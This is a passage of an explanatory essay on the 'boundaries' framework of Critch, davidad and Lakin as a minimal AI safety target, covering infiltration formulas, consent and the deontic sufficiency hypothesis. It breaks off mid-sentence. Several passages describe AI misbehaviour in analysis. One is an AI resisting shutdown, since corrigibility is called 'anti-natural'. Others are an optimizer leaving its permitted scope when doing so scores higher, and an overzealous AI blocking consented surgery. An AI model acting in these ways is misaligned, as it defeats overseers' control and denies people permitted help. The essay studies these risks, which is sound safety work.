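# Respecting the boundaries of persons, groups and institutions as a minimal target for AI safety

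## What a boundary is and how a violation is measured

Several researchers have proposed that a powerful AI could be safe even if its designers lacked a full account of human values, as long as it did not violate the boundaries of persons, groups and institutions. A boundary here is whatever physically or informationally separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a person's skin or a country's border. An AI that respected these boundaries would not kill people, seize control of their minds or break into their computer networks.

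The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers often describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes more. Nobody knows how to write such a function for humanity and build a machine to pursue it, and people disagree about what should go into it. Three people have done much of the work on boundaries as an alternative. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, supplied the concept and its mathematics. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and later designed the Safeguarded AI programme at the British funding agency ARIA, made it part of a plan for controlling advanced AI. Chris Lakin explained the idea in shorter posts and organized workshops on it.

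### What counts as a boundary

In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), Critch uses "boundary" to mean a layer that "physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment". His six examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a digital firewall around a local network, the lasting separation of two social groups, and a national border. Not all of these are physical barriers, since a firewall is software and two social groups may be separated only by habit. Critch writes of living systems rather than agents to include a person who is not currently pursuing any goal, or a country whose government is internally divided.

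He also distinguishes boundaries from constraints and social norms in general. A boundary, on his account, is a feature of the world that an outsider could discover, and its location does not depend entirely on the judgement of the system inside it. Norms exist because people hold to them, and they can grow up around a boundary. In one of his examples, a man named Alex wants to hug his boss in a culture where people do not touch each other without consent. The boss's skin would be there under any customs, and the norm adds a margin of personal space and a requirement to ask permission before crossing it. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, prefers the word "membrane" for the same thing, partly because a membrane is alive and keeps itself intact when the environment disturbs it.

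This claim to objectivity is stronger for some of the examples than for others. A biologist can find a cell membrane under a microscope without asking anyone's opinion. A fence low enough to step over separates two families mainly because both families treat it as a separation. In another of Critch's examples, a man named Cory has violent thoughts about a friend and keeps them to himself. Critch says the boundary can be seen as enclosing the violent thoughts, or as enclosing everything else and protecting it from them, and the facts about Cory do not seem to determine which view is correct.

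Critch came to the concept through a gap in bargaining theory, the part of game theory that tries to predict which deal two parties will strike. The standard solutions need a "disagreement point", meaning what each party gets if the talks fail. They treat it as fixed, but in practice either party can threaten to make the other's fallback worse. John Nash, whose bargaining solution is the best known, acknowledged this problem in 1953. A fallback stays constant only if something protects it from what happens in the negotiation. For many people, their home provides that protection, because they can walk out of the talks, go home, shut the door and be no worse off than before. Critch suggested that boundaries provide the fixed disagreement point that the theory lacks. He planned his series of posts, the *«Boundaries» Sequence*, to lead from this gap in game theory to existential risk, the risk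 that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the first post that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others had long stressed the importance of boundaries for living things. Critch agreed and said he was claiming novelty only in economics, game theory and other fields that use utility functions.

### The four parts of the model

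The mathematics comes in a later post, Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). It starts from the whole world and cuts it up. The world passes through a sequence of states, one per tick of a clock, and each state depends on the past only through the state just before it. A state in this sense is complete, down to the last detail. Critch then splits it into four parts which together leave nothing out and count nothing twice:

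- V, the inside of the system, which he calls the viscera. For a person this includes thoughts and memories as well as organs.
- P, the passive boundary, meaning those features of the boundary that the environment mainly controls. These are the system's perceptions, such as the pattern of light on a retina.
- A, the active boundary, meaning those features that the inside mainly controls. These are its actions, such as the movements of hands and mouth.
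- E, the environment, which is everything else.

The parts only have to influence one another in the right order, and they need not be tidy regions of space. The environment acts on the passive boundary, which acts on the inside. The inside acts on the active boundary, which acts on the environment. In the ideal case, four direct influences are absent: from the environment to the inside, from the inside to the environment, from the environment to the active boundary, and from the inside to the passive boundary. For Critch, a living system is a part of the world that has this structure and makes decisions that maintain it, as an animal does when it eats, heals and avoids predators.

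Statisticians call a layer of this kind a Markov blanket. It is a set of variables that lies between two sides, so that once you know the state of the blanket, learning about one side doesn't help you predict the other. For example, if a man in a sealed room has a telephone as his only contact with the world, and you know his state of mind and every sound that comes down the line, then finding out who is calling, or from where, won't improve your prediction of what he does next. Those facts can affect him only through the sounds. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) gives a simpler example, in which a lamp affects your brain only through your eyes, which respond to the light and send signals to the brain.

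Critch's full name for a boundary is an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because inward and outward influence have separate channels, P and A. It is approximate because every real boundary leaks. Viruses get into people in ways they cannot control, Lakin notes, and a brain's electrical activity spreads faintly into the space around it. So a violation can't be defined as any influence that bypasses these channels, and the definition needs a measure of how much influence does.

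Markov blankets may also be poorly suited to things that move. If the variables in the model are small regions of space and time, then a grasshopper that might jump left or right has no fixed set of variables around it, and its blanket changes with every jump. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, raised an objection along these lines but later changed his mind, and Lakin then removed his summary of it. A commenter on Lakin's post replied that a blanket is a fact about statistical independence, so it need not follow a particular set of places, but he admitted that he had no complete treatment of moving things.

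### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch measures leaks with mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The mutual information of X and Y is the average number of bits that learning X tells you about Y. The conditional version, written I(X ; Y | Z), is the number of bits that X tells you about Y when you already know Z. With t for the present moment and t+1 for the next, the two leaks at a single step are:

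Infiltration = I( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfiltration = I( Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

The first line measures how much knowing the state of the environment helps you predict what the person will think and do next, if you already know everything about the person now, including what they are perceiving (P). If the boundary is intact, it doesn't help at all, because anything in the environment that matters to the person must first show up in P. The second line measures how much knowing the hidden contents of the person's mind helps you predict what happens outside, if you already know the environment and everything on the person's surface. This should also be zero, because thoughts are supposed to reach the world only through actions.

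Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in another room, and a device sets one bit in a person's brain to match the result, without the person seeing, hearing or feeling anything. Before the device acts, nothing about the person gives a clue to the toss, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards, the bit in the brain matches the coin, so no uncertainty remains. By the first formula, infiltration is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

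Now let the device be faulty, so that it writes the wrong value 11% of the time. Anyone who knows the bit in the brain can still guess the coin, with an 11% chance of error, and the uncertainty left over is

−0.11 × log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 × log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 bit.

Infiltration is therefore about 0.5 bit. A device that is right 89% of the time gets only half of the information through.

In the last case there is no device, and the person looks at the coin on a table in front of them. The result reaches the retina first and the mind a moment later. By then the retina already carries the result, and the formula counts the retina (part of P) as known, so the coin adds no further information and infiltration is 0. The person ends up with the same bit in their head as in the first case, but it got there through the retina.

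These formulas give a value for each time step. Critch leaves open how to combine the values over time, mentioning a plain average, an average that discounts later steps, and the maximum. If the device acts once in a thousand steps, infiltration is 1 bit by the maximum but 0.001 bit by the plain average, so a single devastating intrusion could pass a safety rule based on averages. Critch also sets no threshold, saying only that infiltration must not be too large if the system is to survive.

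The measure also depends on which histories of the world one regards as possible and how likely each is. If the fair coin is replaced with one that always lands heads, the device still writes "heads" into the person's brain, but the mutual information is 0 because the result was never in doubt, so the measure does not register the intrusion. An AI that interfered with everyone in the same, fully predictable way could also score well. Including histories in which the AI acts differently can fix this, but somebody has to decide which histories to include.

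Infiltration does measure a loss of self-direction. Critch describes a system's behaviour by a decision rule, which takes the system's inside, actions and perceptions at one moment and gives probabilities for its inside and actions at the next. The environment is not an input, so the rule can be perfectly accurate only when infiltration is zero. When infiltration is high, a person's own mind and senses no longer account for what the person does. If the system itself decides to open its boundary, as when a person gives consent, the boundary can therefore be crossed without being violated.

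Exfiltration, which corresponds to spying and mind-reading, has had less attention. If a scanner picked up a secret yes-or-no decision through the skull, and both answers were equally likely, the exfiltration would measure 1 bit. Lakin defines boundary violations as infiltration alone and puts exfiltration in a footnote about privacy. The broader usage also counts influence that leaves a system by an abnormal route, so it treats the scan as a boundary violation.

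Nobody has yet shown that a machine could find these boundaries by itself in the real world. Lakin suggests using causal discovery, methods that infer what causes what from data. His evidence is that a researcher in the field, as he remembers it, answered roughly "yeah possibly" when asked whether these methods would work on real agents.

### Violation as a failure of prediction

davidad gave a different definition in January 2024, in a reply under Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*. He begins with a detailed physical model of the world and a simpler, abstract model of a person, in which influence passes only through perception and action. He compares the abstract model with the best rival that has the same parts but allows influence to run between them in any direction. An act violates the boundary if it makes the abstract model predict worse, relative to that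 rival, than it would have done without the act.

The two definitions agree in the coin example. A model of the person that respects the boundary can at best give even odds on the bit in the brain, while the rival model can use the coin to predict the bit with certainty. The gap is 1 bit on the usual logarithmic measure of error. The definitions agree because, under this measure, the average error of the best possible decision rule at a given step equals the infiltration at that step.

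They differ once the abstract model is a fixed description of how people normally work. In the example of the coin that always lands heads, a model of ordinary people would not predict that "heads" appears in someone's brain, so its prediction error reveals the intrusion. For davidad, ordinary speech is not a violation, even if it distracts the listener, because hearing is one of the normal channels. A sound loud enough to cause damage is a violation, because it changes the listener internally in ways that a model of mental states does not describe well.

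He also considers someone who encloses a house in concrete while the owner is at home. He thinks this is probably a violation, because a normal model of people predicts that they can walk out to the nearby streets, and the owner cannot. If the owner was already a prisoner there, a second layer of concrete adds no further error and so no further violation. It is hard to say whether the case is a violation under Critch's formula. The owner sees the concrete through their own eyes and moves their own muscles, and the answer depends on whether a person's location counts as part of the person or part of the environment.

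A drawback of davidad's version is that someone must decide what is normal. He uses "operating conditions" to mean the range of inputs within which the abstract model of a boundary is meant to hold. Physiology can supply this range for loudness, but it is much less clear where the range ends for persuasion or advertising, and davidad calls advertising a weak point of the concept.

### How the idea developed

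According to Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Critch published the first post in July 2022, the formal definition in October and a fourth post, on alignment problems, in December. That month davidad drew on the concept in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), and he did so again in August 2023 in a list of core safety problems. In March 2024 he noted that his Safeguarded AI programme had largely replaced the 2022 plan. Lakin's own posts date mostly from May 2023 to early 2024. Critch, davidad and Lakin all attended the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop in Austin, Texas, in February 2024. A second workshop, on the mathematics, followed in Berkeley in April. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) describes a small group at the Berkeley workshop working through each term and symbol in a talk on control theory.

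Lakin's *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety* (2023), the announcement of the Austin meeting, listed some of what was missing. Critch's formulas assume a single clock for the whole world, and the organizers wanted a version without it. A formal definition was also missing for a boundary protocol, a procedure such as asking for consent that lets one cross a boundary without violating it.

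## What the rule forbids and what it permits

An AI that followed the rule would not kill people, lock them up, steal from them, break into their computers, or read their minds and private data. These acts violate different parts of the definition, and theft and hacking violate it only if boundaries enclose more than the human body.

### The clear prohibitions

Killing is the clearest example of what the rule forbids. *Protecting agent boundaries* (Lakin, 2024) uses the example of a sword going into a cat. Once the blade is through the skin, its position determines what happens to the cat's organs, regardless of what the cat sees or feels. In Critch's notation, the environment (E) acts on the cat's inside (V) without passing through its perceptions (P), which is infiltration. If the cat dies, it also stops being a living system under Critch's definition, because it no longer makes decisions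 that keep it and its boundary going.

Lakin noticed at the Austin workshop that he had been conflating the violation of a boundary with its dissolution, and he separated them in *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* (2024). An act merely violates a boundary if it overrides someone's control over it but the boundary survives. It dissolves the boundary if it destroys the capacity for control. Injecting harmless saline into someone's arm is a violation, and injecting deadly poison is a dissolution. He draws the same contrast between stealing from a house and burning it down, and between entering a closed country illegally and overthrowing its government. He thinks preventing dissolution matters more for safety. A commenter asked what happens when violations repeat. If somebody forces harmless injections on you several times a day, or burgles you too often for you to build up any possessions,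 the total may amount to a dissolution, which an AI that checked its acts one at a time would miss.

A prisoner's senses and muscles still work, but the prisoner's actions no longer have their normal effect on the world, since the prisoner can walk but can't get anywhere. Critch's two leak formulas may not capture this, but davidad's definition does. It also covers enclosing an occupied house in concrete.

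A boundary drawn only at the skin would not cover theft, so the boundary has to run around a household and its belongings. When a burglar takes a necklace from a drawer, the burglar's choice changes the contents of the house without any decision by the family, which is infiltration. The necklace also leaves the house without the family having sent it out, which is exfiltration. Critch treats company accounts the same way, so moving money from one company to another without permission is also a boundary violation in his view.

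Computers are perhaps the easiest systems to handle, because an administrator has usually written down who may do what. In the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Lakin divides a boundary into what only you can observe and what only you can control, and compares these with read and write permissions. Copying a file without permission is exfiltration, and altering it without permission is infiltration. Lakin links this to work on the object-capability model by Mark Miller, a computer security researcher at the Foresight Institute. Under that model, a program gets access to a file or other resource only if it needs it, and cryptography can enforce the limit.

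Reading a person's mind is exfiltration even if it leaves the person unharmed and free to act. In the written dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), Lakin suggested that other people are sovereign from your point of view only as long as you lack information about what goes on inside them. He thought the idea of a boundary around someone would stop making sense if you had a detailed scan of their brain and could simulate it. davidad had a related concern that an AI with a good enough model of people might treat them like computer-controlled characters in a video game, whose moves it can calculate, and leave them out of any bargain. He suggested using boundaries to pick out the humans in the world and then counting them as players even if the AI can predict what they will do, though he said he hadn't thought much about it. He said his ultimate goal was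 to formalize injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. He borrowed this division from the philosopher Garrett Cullity.

The rule also covers an AI's dealings with its supervisors, but there it mainly protects the supervisors. Critch wants people to be able to shut an AI down, stop one of its actions or rewrite its code, so the AI has to open its own boundary to them. It also must not tamper with their perceptions, actions or thoughts while they decide whether to step in.

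### Seven test questions

Under Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, a commenter asked whether seven acts would "pierce" a boundary. davidad answered each one, with varying confidence.

| Act | Is it a violation? | davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking, so that you get distracted | Probably not | Speech reaches you through hearing, a normal channel. Sound that does damage would be a violation. |
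| Destroying all your food sources without touching your body | Almost surely not | The prohibitions don't cover this, so an AI would also need a few positive goals, such as supplying food and clean water. |
| Keeping back a cure while you die | Definitely not | Failing to help has no effect compared with not acting. |
| Enclosing your house in concrete while you are inside | Probably | People can normally walk to the nearby streets, and you no longer can. |
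| Giving you, for free, food that you would have bought | Probably not | The food is within the normal range, and you have the usual control over whether to accept it. |
| Offering you a bad trade that you will accept because of an ad you just saw | Definitely not | The trader exploits a tendency of yours without having corrupted it. |
| Showing you the ad | Maybe | Ordinary advertising is a normal form of human contact. An unprecedentedly powerful stimulus would not be. |

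Under davidad's test, which compares what happens with an act to what would have happened without it, a person who keeps a cure in a drawer violates no boundary because there is no act to compare. Another commenter asked whether he was sure of this even when the disease is about to violate the patient's boundary and the cure would prevent it. On davidad's reasoning, withholding the cure is still not a violation, since it is the disease that violates the boundary. The verdict would be different for an AI whose task was to protect boundaries as well as respect them.

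The comparison gets harder when the AI is already involved. Suppose an AI runs a patient's ventilator and then switches it off. If "without the act" means that the ventilator keeps running, the AI caused the death. If it means that the AI was never there, the patient would have died anyway and the AI only stopped helping. The definition doesn't specify which comparison to use. Lakin suggested an answer for some of these cases in a reply to a critic under his compilation. He wrote that a person who makes a promise gives the other person a piece of themselves, and the other person plans around it, so breaking the promise is a kind of theft. By that standard, an AI that had agreed to run the ventilator would violate a boundary by stopping. But nothing physical crosses the patient's skin when the AI breaks its promise, and the model doesn't include the idea that an agreement creates something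 that can be stolen.

davidad thinks the rule permits a trader to make a bad trade that only takes advantage of someone else's ad, but he hesitates over the advertiser. A seller could therefore hire someone else to do the persuading and stay within the rule. This loophole matters because the rule doesn't reliably catch the advertiser. davidad admits that familiar forms of advertising are "already pretty bad" and that his definition permits them because they are familiar. He wants additional criteria for psychological harm, above all for superhuman persuasion.

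In his own answers to the commenter, Lakin moved away from treating a violation as "a necessarily objective phenomenon", since it is not visible from every perspective. He didn't much care whether distracting speech counted as a violation. He preferred to ask which actions by which people would best prevent the distraction, and he thought that in everyday life the listener should usually learn to be less distractible. He argued that other people's boundaries are hard to know, and that anyone who simply accepts what others say their boundaries are is easy to exploit. He made an exception for someone who blows an air horn in your ear, because society has agreed to blame the person with the horn. davidad would reach the same verdict by pointing to the damage to the ear, which a scientist could measure, whereas Lakin's reason depends on an agreement that could have been different.

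Lakin thought that whether destroying someone's food violates their boundaries depends on how far those boundaries extend. If they include property, someone who destroys your food stores has violated your boundary. A commenter pointed out that most people's food sources belong to a farmer. In that case, someone who burns the fields violates the farmer's boundary but not the boundaries of the people who go hungry.

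Extending boundaries outward to cover more harms also causes problems. Another commenter imagined someone who claims a membrane as large as their U.S. state in order to be safe inside it. Other people would constantly have to pierce it, and many people's membranes would overlap. People could live together only by assuming that everyone had consented to most of these intrusions, and the commenter concluded that the membrane would no longer serve any purpose.

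### The surgeon's knife

davidad clears the free food partly because the recipient can refuse it. Surgery is harder, because a patient accepts something that looks exactly like an attack. davidad's example is a person who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a cancerous tumour. The scalpel goes through the skin much as the sword goes into the cat. An AI that protected skin and knew nothing of consent would stop the blade, and neither the patient nor the surgeon could call it off. davidad calls such a system an "overzealous boundary-protector".

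Critch gives part of an answer in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He describes two single-celled organisms, paramecia named Alex and Bailey. Alex opens its boundary to exchange DNA with Bailey. If Alex lets Bailey's own decision rule keep running, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, then DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Consent here means that the crossing accords with the other party's way of making decisions, so it doesn't require language or even a brain.

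But Alex and Bailey both decide at the moment of the exchange, and a surgical patient usually can't. Suppose the patient signs a consent form on Monday and the surgeon operates on Tuesday, under general anaesthetic. Critch's formula measures infiltration over a single time step, and during the operation the surgeon's hand is directly changing the inside of the body while the patient decides nothing, so Monday's signature doesn't lower the result. A formal account would have to carry Monday's permission forward to Tuesday, limit it to this surgeon and this tumour, and let the patient withdraw it in between.

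A boundary protocol would supply such an account. In Lakin's summary of Critch's idea, an agent would find and follow the right protocol for dealing with another agent, which would make all cooperation between them safe. davidad thought this summary roughly right. He wrote that Critch's full vision, if it worked out, would be "strictly superior" to his own, because he had only boundaries and no way to open them. But he could not see how to fill in the mathematics. Since the mathematics of boundaries came from Critch, he hoped Critch would write down some indications of how to do so, with help from others at the workshop. Lakin, writing after the workshop, knew the idea only from conversation and said Critch had not yet written about it online.

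It is also unclear when consent makes a crossing permissible. A commenter gave Lakin the examples of a vaccination that someone has talked you into, a dinner guest who eats your food, and a tourist who means to go home. The commenter asked whether these welcome crossings differ from violations in the visitor's intent, the degree of harm, or a feeling of safety. Another commenter replied that a membrane is a filter, and that the agent who manages it also decides what it lets through. The danger is then that someone manipulates the agent into setting the filter badly. On that view, a vaccination after an honest conversation is fine, but the same vaccination after a lie may not be, even if the patient said yes both times. Lakin notes that consent makes the surgeon's crossing permissible but that in many other cases it does not cancel a violation. He gives no test for telling these cases apart.

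Medicine has more detailed rules. Critch points to the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, as one of the most direct accounts of how an intelligent non-human institution, in this case science, should treat people. The report requires researchers to give volunteers enough information, make sure they understand it, and put no undue pressure on them. An AI could follow rules like these without a formula for them. But the formula for infiltration doesn't measure whether a volunteer understood a form, and davidad was looking for a version that a machine could check mathematically.

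### Consent for one purpose

Most consent covers a particular job. Critch gives the example of an electrician you let into your home to make repairs. The outside world is normally supposed to affect your home only through your decisions, so you are a boundary between the electrician and the house. When you let the electrician in, the repairs you agreed to become the new boundary. The electrician may now affect the house, and through it the rest of your life, but only by making those repairs.

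The idea of a Markov blanket applies here too. If you knew exactly what repairs the electrician had made, learning anything else about the electrician should not help you predict how the rest of your life will go. The electrician may affect your life through the repairs, for example by fixing a heater that warms the living room, but not in other ways, such as by sending an email from your account.

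Critch illustrates the idea with an electrician, who may not sneak into your house and unplug the living room heater, even if this would spare you electrical trouble later. If the electrician overhears you discussing *Game of Thrones* on the phone and makes a joke, that is outside the job too, but nobody would complain to the company. The boundary is only approximate, and small crossings are harmless or even pleasant. Critch also imagines the electrician hacking your broken thermostat to send your mother messages from your email account. This happens through electrical equipment, but it doesn't help fix the thermostat.

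In Critch's last variation, the message asks your mother to bring over some wire cutters, which would help with the repair. He still counts it as a violation, because a thermostat isn't supposed to send emails and an electrician isn't supposed to send them from your account. The verdict is sensible, but it depends on what thermostats and electricians are "supposed" to do. The Markov blanket describes the separation once someone has decided what the job includes, and that decision comes from the contract and from custom.

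Critch calls the behaviour of a good electrician "scoped consequentialism". Consequentialism is the view that one should choose actions by their results. A consequentialist electrician who cared only about a working thermostat would send the email if it helped. A scoped consequentialist also has a scope, which is the set of features of the world that it may consider and use in pursuing its goal. It reasons within that scope and picks the actions there that best achieve the goal. Critch places this between judging every act purely by its results and following rules chosen for their good results.

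The scope limits thinking as well as action. For example, an electrician could work out from a letter on your kitchen table when you will be on holiday, but doing so is not part of the job, even if the electrician never acts on it. This limit on thinking is stricter than most safety rules and harder to check from outside.

Critch also thinks it is a mistake to include the scope in the goal as a penalty for leaving it, but he doesn't say why, only that he hopes to explain. One difficulty is that an AI that maximizes its total score will leave the scope whenever it gains more than the penalty takes away. If it loses 10 points for sending the email but gains 11 from a quicker repair, it will send the email.

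He connects the idea to the question of when an AI has done enough. For many tasks, he says, enough means what it takes to keep some living system going, such as enough food for a person or enough repairs to keep a highway from damaging cars. Work has often gone too far when it starts to violate somebody's boundary. He gives the example of a road project that destroys a beautiful park. He treats the park as having a boundary too, but doesn't say who could consent to crossing it.

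### Cancer, euthanasia and viruses

The surgeon can remove a tumour if the patient agrees, but davidad thought an AI probably couldn't use the rule to make sure that people don't die of cancer. Kolly and Segerie (2023), in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, quote his reason that "cancer takes place inside the Markov Blanket", so a guarantee against it would conflict with preserving the boundary. He said the rule would work for protection from violence and pandemics, since those threats come from outside. He was discussing what the AI must bring about in connection with his 2022 plan, which was meant to keep humanity alive through a short list of prohibitions. His remark doesn't mean that treating cancer is wrong. An AI could treat everyone who asked, but only if it had a working protocol for consent.

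This verdict assumes that the person's boundary is the one that matters. But Critch's first example of a boundary is a cell membrane. At that level, cancer looks like an invasion of healthy tissue, but the surgeon also kills millions of tumour cells, each with its own membrane. The formulas apply to a tumour cell just as they do to a patient, though nobody thinks that the surgeon wrongs the tumour. davidad avoids the problem by saying which boundaries he means. In his dialogue with Lakin, he agreed that they are to a first approximation those around humans, and to some degree those around plants and animals and perhaps nations and institutions. This is a reasonable moral choice, but it can't be derived from a causal diagram.

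Two parts of Critch's account conflict over euthanasia. A commenter on the dialogue, miyazono, asked whether euthanasia is always a violation if the boundary of the body depends on the continuation of life. It isn't by the test Critch applies to the paramecia, because the patient's own decision rule leads to the request and the doctor acts in accordance with it. But Critch also defines a living system by decisions that keep it in existence, and a decision to die does the opposite. In Lakin's terms, a lethal injection clearly dissolves the boundary. davidad's test also suggests a violation, since a normal model of a living person predicts very badly what happens to the body after the injection, and he has no protocol that would excuse it. Whether a country permits or forbids assisted dying, it would have to tell an AI which of these considerations takes priority.

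miyazono also asks how the rule should treat different quantities of a poison. Feeding someone cyanide is killing, but it is less clear how to treat giving them a little alcohol, or a lot. davidad's answer about free food partly answers this, since the food has to be within the range that people normally encounter and the person has to be free to refuse it. That rules out cyanide, but for alcohol it puts the limit wherever normal drinking ends, and miyazono could not think of a single rule that everyone would find compelling.

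Viral infection raises a doubt about the idea of a normal channel. A participant in the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* asked whether a virus violates a cell's boundary by infecting it. Viruses generally don't tear their way in, and the cell lets some of them in as it lets in nutrients. The questioner could not distinguish the two cases without mentioning what the cell prefers, which the concept of a boundary was supposed to make unnecessary.

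Critch's formula might distinguish the virus from a sugar molecule. A receptor on the cell's surface responds to the virus's outer coat, and that response carries no information about the genes inside. Those genes then change what the cell does, so information reaches the inside without having been available to the cell's perceptions. A sugar molecule has little such hidden content. However, the result depends on where one draws the boundary. If the virus counts as part of the passive boundary P while the cell is swallowing it, then P briefly contains the genes, and the formula gives no infiltration.

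davidad's definition appears to do better. A model of a healthy cell predicts that it will go on with its metabolism, and an infected cell makes copies of the virus. The prediction fails for the virus and holds for the sugar. But viruses have been infecting cells for a very long time. A model of how cells typically behave, infections included, would predict the infected cell quite well, and the violation would then largely disappear from the measurement. Familiar advertising escapes davidad's test in the same way. To rule out the virus, someone has to say that the healthy cell is the standard, however common the infection may be.

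### When a boundary begins and who draws it

The definition also assumes one system with one boundary. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* objected that people do not start out with boundaries. A baby grows inside its mother and becomes separate by degrees. It has no boundary before conception, and the commenter asked whether it has a full one at age 10, 15 or 20. A dying person may lose the ability to make decisions over several years. Two people locked in a tiny closet can hardly keep any personal space, but they still need some way to get along. The commenter therefore proposed asking which boundaries would be effective in a given situation instead of treating boundaries as fixed facts. Lakin replied that he liked the first two examples but would not call something a boundary if people had to set it up.

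miyazono raised the same problem more sharply, asking when a fetus gets its own boundary. The formula for infiltration can measure how strongly the mother's body influences the fetus at each stage. But the influence changes gradually, and a measurement of it cannot say at what value an AI should begin to protect the fetus against others, or against the mother's own decisions.

miyazono did not regard this as fatal. Some boundaries have one obvious location, as in the case of the patient on the operating table, and for others people must choose among several candidates. Property and the borders of a municipality belong to the second group, and they already vary with local law and custom. An AI system could simply adopt the boundaries that the law of a place protects. This would make the system easier to introduce, because nobody would have to rewrite the law or enforce only the part of it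 that follows from the mathematics. It would also mean that an AI behaves differently on two sides of a border, and that a bad law about whose body or property counts would become a bad rule for the AI. miyazono guessed that boundaries that emerge without any such choice may be enough for preserving life, which might be all that the workshop's participants had in mind.

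## The argument that safety needs less than human values

An AI could respect every boundary and still be useless, unfair or unpleasant to deal with. The people who propose the rule accept this. They want it to prevent catastrophe while humanity works on everything else, and the case in their writings comes down to four premises:

1. An AI catastrophe would involve boundary violations on a large scale, or one of a few other losses that people can name in advance, such as the loss of clean water.
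2. An outsider can work out where the boundaries are without knowing what anyone values.
3. An AI can do valuable work while keeping violations close to zero.
4. People can solve the rest of the alignment problem later.

If all four are true, designers could make a powerful AI safe without a full specification of human values. davidad has argued for each of them, while Critch's work mainly supports the claim that outsiders can find boundaries. In *Safety First*, Lakin argues that avoiding extinction, suffering on an enormous scale and other actively bad outcomes should come before the separate goal of getting everything we want. Researchers often call this second goal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought it through. Most of the post is quotations from davidad, who commented that he could hardly fail to endorse it.

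Lakin calls the smaller goal an "MVP morality", after "minimum viable product", software developers' term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. In *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* he gives two reasons for building it on boundaries. Boundaries seem to explain why many acts are wrong when it is otherwise hard to say why, and it seems possible to turn them into an algorithm.

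### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

davidad published his version of the claim in December 2022 and named it the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. Philosophers use "deontic" for matters of duty and prohibition. In his plan, people and AI systems build a world-model, a model of how the world develops that humans understand as well as they understand existing science. An AI then searches for a course of action, and a checker tests it against the model before anyone carries it out. The hypothesis is about what the checker should look for. In davidad's words, a phrase at a time:

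- It asserts the existence of "a human-understandable set of features of finite trajectories in such a world-model". A trajectory is one possible course of events, and a finite one stops at a set time. Each feature gives the whole course of events a score.
- The features are "taking values in (−∞, 0]", so a score is zero or negative. If the features measure violations, zero means that there were none. No score is ever positive, so the AI can't build up credit with good deeds and spend it on a violation.
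- We must have grounds to be "reasonably confident" of one implication, that "all these features being near 0 implies high probability of existential safety".
- The last condition is practical: "saturating them at 0 is feasible with high probability, using scientifically-accessible technologies".

People attack and rob one another every day, so scores that covered everyone's behaviour couldn't start near zero. In a footnote, davidad dealt with this by having the scores count only the difference that the AI's own actions make. This would apply for a fixed period at the start, while the AI builds planetary-scale infrastructure.

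The hypothesis doesn't mention boundaries. They are davidad's candidate for the features, and he was optimistic largely because Critch and Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, had made progress in formalizing them. He wrote his hope as a chain:

All principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't kill everyone

Q stands for some property that a course of events can have. The first arrow means that a world run on all the principles humanity would ideally endorse would have property Q, so Q is a weaker requirement than a complete morality. The second means that if Q holds, humanity survives. davidad described the gap between the two ends as a "vast moral gulf", which leaves a lot of room for a suitable Q. If Q means that nobody violates any boundary, the first arrow is less certain to hold than the second, since people might on reflection endorse a few violations,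 such as a compulsory quarantine.

Kolly and Segerie report that he illustrated the idea with noise. You can be confident that your hearing is safe if the sound pressure stays below 80 decibels, even without a deep understanding of music. Anyone with a sound meter can check the limit without judging the music. The limit also allows terrible music, just as the boundary rule allows a dull or unequal future. But the 80-decibel limit is trustworthy because doctors have learned from many cases how noise damages the ear, and nobody has that kind of experience with AI destroying humanity.

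In January 2023 davidad commented that another researcher's list of possible alignment targets for AI left out his current favourite, to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". He thought this target "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic as 'human values'" and "nowhere near as anti-natural or buck-passing as corrigibility". Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. It is anti-natural because an AI with almost any goal will achieve less of that goal if it is switched off, and so has a reason to resist. It is buck-passing because a perfectly corrigible AI relies on its operators to know what is safe. If they ask it to design a plague, its corrigibility gives it no reason to refuse. An AI that cared about boundaries would have a reason to refuse, and it wouldn't need a view on art, religion or the good life. However, defending boundaries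 requires an AI to do more than avoid violating them itself.

### What a catastrophe would involve

In the familiar scenarios for an AI catastrophe, an AI violates the boundaries of bodies, countries or companies, for example by releasing an engineered virus, starting a war or taking over the world's computer networks. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, gives a more general reason to expect such violations. He thinks that an optimizer, a system that searches hard for whatever scores best, will tend to violate boundaries unless it specifically respects them. Other people's property and attention are useful for almost any purpose, and a search that ignores boundaries has more ways to get them.

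Critch applies this to the way people build AI systems. A trained model runs, a training process adjusts the model to score well on some goal, and people try out different statements of the goal. He argues that if the model and the training process become powerful enough while people put too little work into the goal, they learn to break the simplified picture of the world that people had in mind. He writes this picture as a map, Abstr, from the full state of the world w to a simpler state. The picture is useful as long as

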